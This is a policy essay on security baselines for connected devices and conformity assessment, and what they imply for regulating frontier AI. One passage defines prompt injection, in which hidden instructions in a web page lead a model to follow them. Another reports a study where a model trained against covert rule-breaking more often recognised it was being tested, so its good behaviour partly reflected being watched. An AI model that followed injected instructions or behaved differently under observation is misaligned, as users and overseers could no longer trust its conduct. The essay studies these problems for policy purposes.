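The third duty is to publish the defined support period, with an end date. This is the minimum time for which the manufacturer will provide security updates. A reader without technical knowledge must be able to understand the published information. If the manufacturer sells the product on its own website, it must display the period as prominently as the product's main characteristics. The manufacturer may extend the period but may not shorten it.

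Only the password duty directly changes how a device works. The others require the company to publish information. Their main advantage is that a regulator can check them quickly and cheaply, and a small importer can understand them.

The Regulations leave large gaps, however. They do not require a device to have a password, or stop a user from choosing "123456". They set no minimum support period. The duty to publish a support period covers only hardware and software that can receive security updates, so on this wording a camera that can never be updated falls outside it. ETSI's standard, by contrast, requires an update mechanism on any device capable of having one. A home camera could also meet all three UK duties while sending its video over the internet unencrypted, which ETSI's standard forbids.

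I expect an AI law to face much the same pressure to keep the list short. Requirements that ministers can explain in a sentence are easier to pass, but they may cover only a small part of the risk.

### The cost of citing a fixed edition

A manufacturer that relies on deemed compliance can follow the matching provisions of ETSI EN 303 645 or, for vulnerability reports, parts of the international standard ISO/IEC 29147. The Regulations name the exact edition of each document, which for EN 303 645 is version 2.1.1, from June 2020.

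ETSI replaced that version in September 2024. Ministers have since amended the Regulations twice, in February and December 2025, but kept the old reference both times. The December amendment even added the latest specification of Singapore's labelling scheme, from April 2025.

Citing an older edition has done little harm so far, because the four provisions that matter in UK law have changed little. A manufacturer that works to the 2024 edition mainly has to check its wording against the older text. Citing a fixed edition also lets companies know what the law requires and prevents a private standards body from changing those requirements without Parliament. But an AI standard will probably become outdated much faster than a rule about passwords. A law that cites a particular edition of an AI standard therefore needs a quick procedure for replacing that edition, and ideally a date by which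 ministers must decide whether to replace it.

### AI security standards

The UK has repeated for AI the first part of the process it followed for devices. DSIT published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025, which has thirteen principles, like the device code. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April, and into a European standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026. Going from code to European standard took about a year, compared with twenty months for devices.

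The principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI's specification breaks them down into 72 items and again separates "shall" from "should". A developer that follows it must keep an inventory of its models and data, control access to them, and test security before release. The developer must also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and prepare a plan for incidents. The company that operates the system must log what the system and its users do.

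Some of these items are as concrete as anything in the device standard. For example, a developer that distributes model files must publish a cryptographic hash of them, which works as a fingerprint. Anyone who downloads the files can recalculate the hash to see whether somebody has altered them. The check takes almost no effort and gives a yes-or-no answer.

Other items use the same "shall" for problems that nobody has solved. Developers must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. In prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and a model that reads the text follows them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped write the code, warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A company can reduce the risk by limiting what the model can do, but it can't honestly declare that its system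 withstands the attack.

The standards deliberately leave out a larger problem, the harm a model itself could do or help someone do. They are cyber security standards, so they mainly protect an AI system and its data from attackers. They do not require a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they set no level of ability above which it should hold a model back. Operators should monitor logs for unexpected behaviour, but nobody has to show that the model will not deceive its users or act against their instructions. A developer could therefore follow all 72 items and still release a model that gives dangerous help to any paying customer.

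Misuse by authorized users is one of the main dangers with frontier models, and device standards face a milder version of it. ETSI notes that its examples mainly protect users from unknown outsiders, while an abusive partner may control the household's camera, heating or door lock. A unique password does not help if the abuser set it. ETSI suggests keeping evidence of activity on the device, changing the law and raising public awareness, and accepts that better design may not remove the risk.

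### The EU code of practice

The EU has tried to cover dangerous abilities and behaviour directly. The Commission published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 10 July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to models that pose systemic risk, which in practice come from a few companies.

A developer that signs the chapter starts by writing a framework for managing risk. It must then consider four dangers for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

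This covers much more than the ETSI standards, but it is a different kind of requirement. An official can check that the framework exists, that the developer considered all four dangers, and that it submitted the report. But the code sets no common limit on how much help a model may give someone building a weapon. Each developer proposes its own, and two careful companies could choose different limits. The AI Office can challenge a weak limit, but it has to argue from the evidence because the code doesn't specify a number.

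The chapter's rules on protecting model weights look much more like a device baseline. Developers should keep a register of everywhere they store the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and stop staff from copying them to unmanaged devices. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same goal. The drafters could be specific here because security engineers have protected other valuable files in these ways for years.

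Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act. Signing has less legal force than deemed compliance under the UK's device security rules, because only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity under the Act.

### When the law comes before the standard

The AI Act also sets broad requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing people for credit. These requirements include human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, and the Act relies on harmonised standards to supply the detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

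Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Companies faced penalties under rules that nobody had yet spelled out, so the EU postponed the duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

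The UK avoided this problem with devices because the voluntary code and EN 303 645 both came before the law.

The difficulty of the subject was surely one reason the AI standards were late. A committee can agree on what a unique password is much faster than on what counts as adequate human oversight of a hiring system. But standards committees also work by consensus and rely heavily on experts lent by companies, and many businesses wanted a delay.

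The code of practice for general-purpose models took less than a year to draft, mainly because it lets developers set many of the details. Legislators who want rules for frontier AI soon will probably have to leave many details to developers at first, then replace some of that discretion with firmer requirements as experts agree on them.

### Which AI requirements suit a baseline

The device rules suggest that a baseline works best where people know how a product fails and agree on a cheap fix. The password requirement fits this well because the Mirai botnet had exploited default passwords on a huge scale, and engineers already knew how to give each device its own password.

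The support period fits less well. Nearly everyone agreed that devices need security updates, but it is hard to set a minimum period that is fair for both a cheap plug and an expensive fridge. Ministers therefore required companies to publish a support period but let them choose its length. Disclosure is a reasonable fallback when people can't agree on what to require.

Regulators can create agreement instead of waiting for it. Few manufacturers adopted the voluntary British code, and waiting for the rest to follow would not have worked. But the disagreement over devices was mostly about who should pay, and engineers did not doubt that unique passwords work. For some AI risks, experts disagree about whether any available fix works, and passing a law won't resolve that disagreement.

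The table applies this test to some requirements that an AI law might include.

| Candidate requirement | Is there an agreed and affordable fix? | What a baseline could require now |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Yes against ordinary criminals, no against the most capable states | Encryption, strong logins, few people with access, a register of copies |
| A channel for reporting flaws | Yes | A published contact and reply times, for harmful behaviour as well as security flaws |
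| Incident logs | Mostly, for hosted models | Logs of important actions, kept for a fixed period |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Only partial fixes | Limits on what a model can do without a person's approval |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Tests exist, but experts dispute the pass mark | Testing before release, with the methods and results disclosed |
| Proof that a model will not misbehave | No | Disclosure of what the developer tested and found |

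The baseline should include weight security, but baseline measures won't stop every attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights and five levels of protection. The lower levels use measures that many companies already know. The highest, meant to withstand the most capable states, was beyond what any developer could achieve at the time. A camera baseline can reasonably ignore such attackers because few of them care about one household's camera. But they would want to steal frontier weights, so the largest developers need stronger duties on top of the baseline. Weight security also does nothing for an open-weight model once the developer has published it.

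The requirement for a reporting channel could come almost word for word from the UK Regulations. The main change would be to define what people can report. A conventional security team may treat a stolen password as a flaw but dismiss a prompt that makes the model explain how to build a weapon. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI developers need to accept reports of a much wider range of flaws and protect researchers who report them in good faith. Both changes are cheap compared with training a frontier model.

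Logging is also technically simple for a hosted model, because every request passes through the developer's or operator's computers. Privacy is harder. Conversations may contain medical details or business secrets, so the law should specify which events companies must record, how long they must keep the records and who may read them. Developers of open-weight models cannot log what happens on other people's machines, so requiring them to do so would only lead to false declarations.

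Good behaviour is the hardest case. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. The training may well have helped, but the result doesn't show how often the model would misbehave when it believed its actions were real.

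A baseline rule that "the model shall not deceive its users" would be harder to enforce than the similarly simple ban on default passwords. A developer could not know whether its declaration of compliance was true, and a regulator would struggle to prove it false before something went wrong. Requiring developers to publish their tests, including the failures, would give outsiders something to check.

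## Choosing between self-declaration, independent assessment and prior approval

A list of requirements doesn't specify who checks that a product meets them. From least to most strict, the options are roughly self-declaration, independent assessment and prior approval. Each stricter option costs more and should make the result easier to trust, though an outside check may add little assurance if the manufacturer chooses and pays the checker.

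### What each arrangement costs and proves

Self-declaration, which the UK chose for connectable products, requires some paperwork and some of the engineers' time. A declaration proves only that the company was willing to sign it. However, if a regulator later finds a shared default password in a camera, for example, it already knows which company declared that the camera complied.

An outside body can start by reading the manufacturer's documents. A reviewer will notice a missing update policy or contradictory answers, but can't tell whether the device behaves as the documents describe. Independent testing can show whether it does, but only for the version and attacks tested. The manufacturer has to pay for the testing, hand over samples or code, and wait for the results.

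Under prior approval, officials must review whatever evidence exists and approve a product before it is released. The main advantage is that they can stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone. But prior approval delays every product, including the safe ones, and the authority needs enough skilled staff to avoid long queues.

### Singapore's four levels

Singapore's labelling scheme for connected devices, which began in October 2020, combines most of these steps. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) sets out what a manufacturer must do at each level.

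For a Level 1 label, a camera maker declares that it avoids universal default passwords, handles reports of vulnerabilities and keeps the software updated. It attaches evidence such as screenshots, process charts and work instructions. An approved laboratory reads the file and gives a reasoned verdict on each requirement, but does not have to test the camera. The maker then sends everything to the agency, which does its own review and can ask the maker and the laboratory for a presentation before it awards the label. Level 2 uses the same procedure but covers all the mandatory requirements of EN 303 645.

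Level 3 is the first level at which the laboratory examines the product's software. The maker must show that it considered security throughout design and maintenance, and must hand over the camera's built-in software and phone app in a readable form, with a list of their components. The laboratory scans these files for common coding errors, known vulnerabilities in other companies' components, and malware. Because the scanners raise many false alarms, the laboratory must justify each alarm it dismisses. The maker fixes the real errors and the laboratory scans again. The agency expects this work to take about three to five working days, including the report. It says that a device that passes would probably resist unskilled attackers who rely on ready-made tools.

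Level 4 adds a "black box" penetration test, in which the laboratory's staff try to break into the device without knowledge of its internal design.

| Level | What the laboratory does | Agency's application fee since April 2025 (Singapore dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews evidence for three basic requirements | 57 |
| 2 | Reviews evidence for all mandatory requirements of the standard | 142 |
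| 3 | Also reviews the design process and scans the software | 633 |
| 4 | Also tries to break into the device | 2,347 |

The fees come from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025) and exclude laboratory charges. Since 1 April 2025, the agency has required an approved laboratory to review Level 1 and 2 applications before it will process them. It cut the Level 2 fee from 418 to 142 dollars on the same day, so applicants probably now pay laboratories part of what they used to pay the agency.

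The scheme's specification describes Levels 1 and 2 as based "solely on declaration of conformity by the manufacturer", but in practice they are stricter than the UK's self-declaration because two organisations read the evidence before the manufacturer gets its label. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, Finland recognised only Levels 3 and 4 because the Finnish label requires independent laboratory tests.

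Singapore's labelling scheme is voluntary for most manufacturers, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) Registration* page lists at least Level 1 as a condition of sale for Wi-Fi routers. This amounts to prior approval without product testing under the label, because the agency has to accept the paperwork before a shop can sell the router. In its notice *Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers*, the consultancy Eleos Compliance expects the minimum to rise to Level 2 by the end of 2027. Stricter rules make sense for routers, since an attacker who controls one can reach the other devices in the home.

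### When EU manufacturers need an outside body

In the EU, how much outside checking a manufacturer needs depends on the product and the available standards. The EU's radio equipment rules have covered the cybersecurity of most internet-connected wireless devices since 1 August 2025. The matching standard, EN 18031, has one part for internet-connected equipment, one for devices that handle personal data, such as toys and wearables, and one for devices that handle money.

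A manufacturer that applies the relevant parts of the standard in full may assess its own product. If it departs from them, or relies on a clause that the European Commission declined to recognise, it must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has appointed to assess products. For example, a camera maker may assess its own camera if it requires every owner to set a password, but it needs a notified body if it lets owners skip that step.

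Even then, under the usual procedure, the notified body examines the technical documents and the test results in them. The directive does not require it to examine an actual device, so it can certify a camera without having tested it.

The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, sorts digital products into classes. The Commission expected about 90% of them to fall into the default class, where manufacturers may always assess their own products. Two other classes cover "important" products, which are those that protect other products or whose failure could harm many users or systems.

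Class I includes routers, password managers, operating systems, smart locks, security cameras and general-purpose voice assistants for the home. Their makers may assess themselves only if they fully apply a recognised standard, an official EU specification or a suitable EU certification scheme. An outside body must assess Class II products, such as firewalls. However, makers of free and open-source software in either of these "important" classes may assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation, presumably because anyone can then check it. For a few "critical" products, such as smart cards, the Commission can make EU certification compulsory.

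In the radio rules and in Class I, the lack of a standard pushes the manufacturer toward an outside assessor. A company that checks itself against a detailed public standard leaves a record of checks that others can repeat. Without one, the company judges its own work by criteria it chose, so an outside assessment matters more.

### The problem with choosing your own examiner

In Singapore and the EU, the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory or notified body. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) describes the danger of this arrangement in the Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of computer products. Under an older American scheme, the government paid to evaluate products it wanted to buy. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor pays, so it has a reason to look for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions, charge the least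 and finish soonest. Strict laboratories lose customers to lenient ones, and buyers rarely notice because both kinds of laboratory issue the same certificate.

Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson documented a failure of this kind in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008). Two card terminals widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, had passed the payment industry's security evaluations. Most of their defences against tampering worked as intended, but the wire that carried data between the customer's card and the terminal was poorly protected. On the Ingenico, the researchers reached it with a bent paperclip through a hole in a compartment that users could open. A criminal could record the card details and PIN there and make a counterfeit magnetic-stripe card. The researchers blamed the evaluation system as well as the designers, because nobody in it had a strong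 reason to look for problems between components that each passed on their own.

One case can't show how often laboratories are lenient with their customers, and an honest laboratory could have missed the security flaw. But laboratories do have an incentive to be lenient, and defenders of private certification have proposed several ways to counter it. Authorities can accredit laboratories, withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and re-test a random sample of certified products. Courts can hold certifiers liable for negligence.

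These measures depend on one another. Suppose a laboratory gains g by passing a product that should fail, mostly in fees and repeat business. If the chance of discovery is p and discovery would cost the laboratory L, leniency pays when

g > p × L

Suppose an assessor gains £50,000 (g) from leniency and loses £1 million (L) if caught; both figures are invented. If the authority re-tests one certified product in fifty and always finds the fault, the expected loss is £20,000 and leniency is profitable. If it re-tests one in ten, the expected loss is £100,000 and leniency is not. Accreditation without re-testing leaves the chance of being caught (p) close to zero, so even a severe penalty deters little.

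The best evidence that such reforms work comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. The plants also cut their emissions, apparently in response to the more honest audits.

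Liability works more slowly. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. The company knew when inspectors were coming, so it could hide the evidence. After the fraud came to light in 2010, the Commission recommended unannounced visits and sample tests. A French appeal court did not find TÜV Rheinland negligent until 2021, eleven years after the fraud was discovered. A laboratory manager deciding whether to please a customer may not worry much about a judgment that far away.

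### Where AI rules and proposals stand

AI laws and proposals now cover almost the whole range, from the developer's own assessment to a government veto.

| Rule or proposal | Who assesses | Link to release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | The developer | The developer must finish before sale; no approval |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | Annual, whatever the release date |
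| US executive order, June 2026 | Government, if the developer agrees | Before release, but voluntary |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | An evaluator that cannot block deployment | No veto |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | A government agency or an authorised private body | Government could block release |

The EU AI Act lets developers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, even if no harmonised standard exists. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, as under the device rules, a developer needs a notified body if it has no recognised standard to apply. The Act's recitals justify self-assessment for other uses by the limited experience of existing certifiers, who mostly come from product safety. The Commission can extend outside assessment to those uses later. General-purpose models have no conformity assessment procedure, although developers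 must evaluate the riskiest ones and the AI Office can examine them.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Annual audits are suited to checking a company's practices, such as whether it follows its own safety framework, but less suited to assessing individual models, because a developer may release several between audits.

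President Trump's executive order of 1 June 2026 left review before release voluntary. The next day, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a provision-by-provision commentary, observes that the blueprint gives much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risk, set thresholds or build the institutions that would assess models. It also notes that the proposed evaluator could not stop a release. A developer could therefore receive a bad report and launch anyway, though it would then have to explain itself to customers, courts and the press.

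In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a stricter regime. Qualified third parties would have to test powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risk. Amodei based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying legislative proposal sets thresholds of more than 10²⁵ training operations and either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in spending on AI research and development.

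Amodei had supported lighter rules until then. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a strict law could have produced pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He wanted developers to disclose their safety work first so that lawmakers could learn from it. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate, and cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed security experts. Someone who accepts his account of 2024 could still disagree about 2026, because we can be sure that a danger exists without having a reliable test for how much of it a given model poses.

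The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's AI safety rules. Three concern the choice of assessor. Gap II is the lack of legal powers to gain access to models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government, but only with the developers' cooperation. Gap III is the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims, and Gap V is the lack of safety evidence before release.

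A duty to produce evidence before release, independent verification and a right of access belong together. Under the duty alone, the developer could write and sign all the evidence, as with the UK's device declaration. Independent verification would let someone else check it, but a verifier without a right of access sees only what the developer chooses to show. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". None of these three measures amounts to prior approval, and the committee treats the missing power to restrict or halt a model as a separate gap.

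Most of these plans don't specify who would pay the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. It proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and fund them independently, similar to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

### The case against stricter assessment

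Critics of compulsory testing worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over far more revenue than a new rival can. They also employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, so a regulator would probably hire from them and might copy their methods.

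The thresholds in Anthropic's proposal partly answer the charge of self-interest. A start-up below the revenue and spending thresholds would be exempt from the tests, however much computing power it used. But a company would face all the requirements as it grew large enough to compete with Anthropic, and a developer whose internal methods became the official test would have a head start. A test can still be useful even if the company proposing it stands to benefit. A better safeguard is to keep covered companies from controlling the choice of tests or testers.

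Self-interest can also produce weak rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American state bills with foreign rules, found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Lawmakers may have been realistic about an unfamiliar technology, but companies may also have had more success in stopping rules they disliked. A scheme that certifies existing practice is inexpensive to adopt but does little to change how companies work.

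Delay is a more practical objection. The FAA says certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. Amodei himself complains in his essay that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so even a three-month review would use up much of its commercial life. It would also delay benefits such as finding and fixing software flaws before criminals discover them.

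Another weakness of the aviation model is that the FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in this way. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing's authorised employees had conflicts of interest and that the FAA had supervised them poorly. A law that requires prior approval for every product can therefore still leave much of the checking to the manufacturer. An AI agency that depended on developers' engineers would face the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

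Officials can limit delay by acting within a deadline. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people for the first time sends its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The same arrangement could work for AI. A developer would submit its evidence and an outside assessor's report, then release the model after a fixed period unless the authority objected. A slow agency could not hold up a release indefinitely, but an overworked one might let a dangerous model through without reviewing the evidence.

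On 6 December 2026, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also said it "would be counterproductive" if a British law led developers to withhold their models (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). This objection matters less to Washington because the most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China.

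The worry that AI developers would keep their models out of Britain has some basis. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would have less to lose by staying out. The device rules offer little reassurance. British shops still sell cameras even though Britain legislated first, but hundreds of other camera makers could have replaced one that left. British companies and researchers would notice at once if they lost access to one of the three or four leading AI developers.

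But Britain's access is already insecure. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes evidence its researchers gave MPs in July that the UK cannot count on access to the most advanced systems. Avoiding burdens on developers would not protect Britain from an American export restriction or a change in a company's strategy. Someone who agrees with Reynolds could reply that insecure access makes it unwise to give developers another reason to leave.

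The force of his argument depends on how strict the law would be. A developer that already gives AISI access before release would lose little if Parliament made that access compulsory. It could lose much more from a British veto that delayed a worldwide launch. The committee also accepts that the UK cannot manage the problem alone. It notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and it has called for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention. Britain could act alone on access and verification, and wait for partners before requiring approval.

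### How strict frontier AI assessment should be

The few frontier AI developers can afford independent assessment much more easily than the makers of cheap devices can. A developer that just met Anthropic's proposed spending threshold would spend $1 billion a year on research, and a $5 million annual assessment would equal 0.5% of that.

But having so few developers makes it harder to keep assessors independent. A device laboratory with two hundred customers can afford to fail one. An AI evaluator with five customers might lose a fifth of its income, so its gain from leniency, g, is larger. The penalty L may also be smaller, because a government with only three competent evaluators will hesitate to ban one. An evaluator may also worry that a harsh report will end its access to the developer's models. For these reasons, an AI scheme needs a legal right of access and central funding more than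 a device scheme does, and a public authority should choose the assessor.

The severity of the possible harm also supports a stricter rule. Self-declaration works tolerably for cameras because the manufacturer can often update or recall a faulty product before it does much damage. A model that helped someone release a dangerous pathogen could cause enormous harm the first time it failed, and if the developer had published the weights, it could not withdraw the model. Checking before release is therefore more valuable for such a model than for a camera.

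The strongest reason for caution about independent assessment and prior approval is that the tests are immature. An outside laboratory that repeats a poor test doesn't make the test better, so if the test misses a dangerous ability, an independent certificate gives people false confidence. If the test raises a false alarm, an authority with a veto may block a useful model. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Framework* that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline, and says it is more confident about some parts of its proposal than others.

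Weak tests are a reason to hesitate before giving anyone a veto, but not a good reason to let developers assess themselves. The EU's device rules call for an outside body when there is no recognised standard, because the manufacturer would otherwise set its own criteria and judge its own product against them. Frontier AI also lacks a recognised standard. An independent assessor can't supply a pass mark that experts haven't agreed on, but it can try attacks the developer didn't think of, report uncertain results that the developer would have a commercial reason to leave out, and disagree with the developer publicly. For now, its report should describe what it found and what it could not determine, instead of certifying that the model is safe.

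A law could require independent assessment of every frontier model now, and have developers submit the report a fixed number of days before release. Developers could then release hosted models unless the authority objected. Open-weight models near the frontier are the best candidates for full prior approval, since their release can't be reversed. Even for these models, the authority should publish the evidence it will accept before it gains the power to refuse. Otherwise developers will have no way to prepare, and courts will find it hard to tell a careful refusal from an arbitrary one.

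## Testing a device against the standard

To check whether a camera meets EN 303 645, an assessor has to turn each provision into something to read, measure or try. ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), published as specification TS 103 701, gives a method for doing this. The 2021 edition corresponds to the version of the standard that UK law still cites, and ETSI published a revised edition in May 2025. British manufacturers don't have to use either edition, but the method shows roughly how much work it takes to check whether a declaration is true.

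### From the manufacturer's forms to a verdict

The manufacturer first identifies the product and fills in two forms. One is the implementation conformance statement, where the manufacturer answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for every provision and gives a reason for each "no" or "not applicable". For example, the maker of a camera without passwords may answer "not applicable" to the password provisions.

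The manufacturer uses the other form, which ETSI calls "implementation extra information for testing", to explain how the product meets each provision the manufacturer claims it meets. The form can run to 29 tables and lists, on topics such as login methods, secret keys, sensors and updates. It gives the tester partial knowledge of the design, so engineers call this grey-box testing. By contrast, the laboratory staff who attack a device for Singapore's Level 4 label have no inside knowledge.

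The tester then looks for errors in the conformance statement. The device fails if the manufacturer answered "no" to a mandatory requirement. It also fails if a "not applicable" answer is plainly wrong, for example if the manufacturer gave that answer for the rules on updates but the camera's menu has an update button.

Most provisions have two kinds of test. In a conceptual test, the tester reads the design information and judges whether the product would meet the provision if the company built it as described. In a functional test, the tester uses the device to see whether it behaves as described. A procedure for a door lock would be little use for a television, so ETSI doesn't prescribe tools or detailed steps, and each laboratory writes its own test plan.

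A test can end in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. A device that fails any test fails the provision being tested, and a device that fails any provision fails overall, so good encryption can't make up for a weak password. If nothing fails but the tester lacks the information or equipment to finish a test, the overall result is inconclusive.

This is strict, but manufacturers have some control over what the verdict covers. They must claim every mandatory requirement that applies, but they can leave out recommendations, even ones their product meets. A manufacturer that claims a recommendation and fails it can withdraw the claim, give a reason, and pass based on the remaining results. Claiming more recommendations means more work and more ways to fail, for the same "pass". ETSI notes that publishing the conformance statement with the verdict would give manufacturers a reason to claim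 more, but it leaves the decision to publish to whoever runs the scheme.

### Testing a camera's password

ETSI provides sample design information for an invented camera, the IPC 2000. The owner can log in to the camera's web page with the username "admin" and a password set at the factory. According to the manufacturer, each unit has its own random 16-character password of uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits. A factory computer generates it using the random-number source built into Unix operating systems. After three wrong guesses, the camera blocks logins for five minutes.

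There are 62 possible characters for each position, so the number of possible passwords is

62¹⁶ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁸

The five-minute block limits an attacker to about 864 guesses a day. If the description is true, nobody will guess the password.

The standard has five provisions on passwords and logins, of which UK law includes the first two in the table.

| Provision | What the tester looks for on paper | What the tester does with the camera | Example of a fail |
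|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit has its own password, or the user sets one | A method that gives every unit a different password | Scans for logins missing from the form and compares the password with its description | The camera has a password login that the manufacturer didn't list |
| Preset passwords are hard to guess | Patterns, common words, links to public information, too few possibilities | Looks for signs that the factory used a different method | The password is the camera's network hardware address |
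| Logins use good cryptography | Methods that appear in a recognised catalogue and have no known practical attack | Records network traffic and may try to force a weaker setting | The camera uses weaker encryption than the form describes |
| Users can easily change the password | Instructions that a user with limited technical knowledge can follow | Changes the password, then tries the old one | The old password still works |
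| Repeated guessing is impracticable | A sufficient delay, lockout or other protection | Makes repeated guesses | The camera accepts a fourth guess immediately |

Suppose a network scan shows that the IPC 2000 also accepts password logins over Telnet, the protocol Mirai used, but the manufacturer left this off its form. The camera fails even if the Telnet password is strong, because the form must list every such login. This rule is useful because attackers look for forgotten logins left over from development.

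A password can also be unique and still fail. If the factory used each camera's network hardware address as its password, no two cameras would share one, so the cameras would pass the first provision. But they would fail the second, because anyone within range of a camera's Wi-Fi could read its address.

A more worrying case is a camera that passes both provisions and still has a guessable password. This could happen if the design team specified the Unix random-number source, but a contractor wrote the factory program with an ordinary random-number function that starts from the current time in seconds. Cameras programmed in different seconds would get different passwords, and all the passwords would look random. The engineer who fills in the form would copy the description from the original design, believing it to be true.

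The camera's design passes on paper. The camera also passes the functional test, because ETSI requires only that there be "no indication" that the factory used a different method, and the tester sees 16 characters of the right types.

However, a week has only 604,800 seconds. An attacker who learns how the program works and which week the cameras were made has at most 604,800 passwords to try. At 864 guesses a day, trying them all on one camera would take 700 days, so its owner is fairly safe. But someone building a botnet doesn't need any particular camera. If 100,000 cameras from that week were reachable online, the attacker could expect to get into about this many on the first day:

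100,000 × 864 ÷ 604,800 ≈ 143

A tester could find the fault by reading the factory program, or perhaps by collecting many passwords and looking for a pattern. ETSI does not require either check. It says the method assumes reliable information from the manufacturer and that the results are less valid without it.

A tester can have accurate information and still miss its significance. According to the sample form for the IPC 2000, a secret key for decrypting software updates is stored in the camera's source code. On a plain reading, this breaks the standard's ban on putting critical keys there, although ETSI says the sample is intended to meet the requirements. If the specialists who wrote the test method can overlook such an entry, a busy laboratory probably can too.

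### How much of the testing software can do

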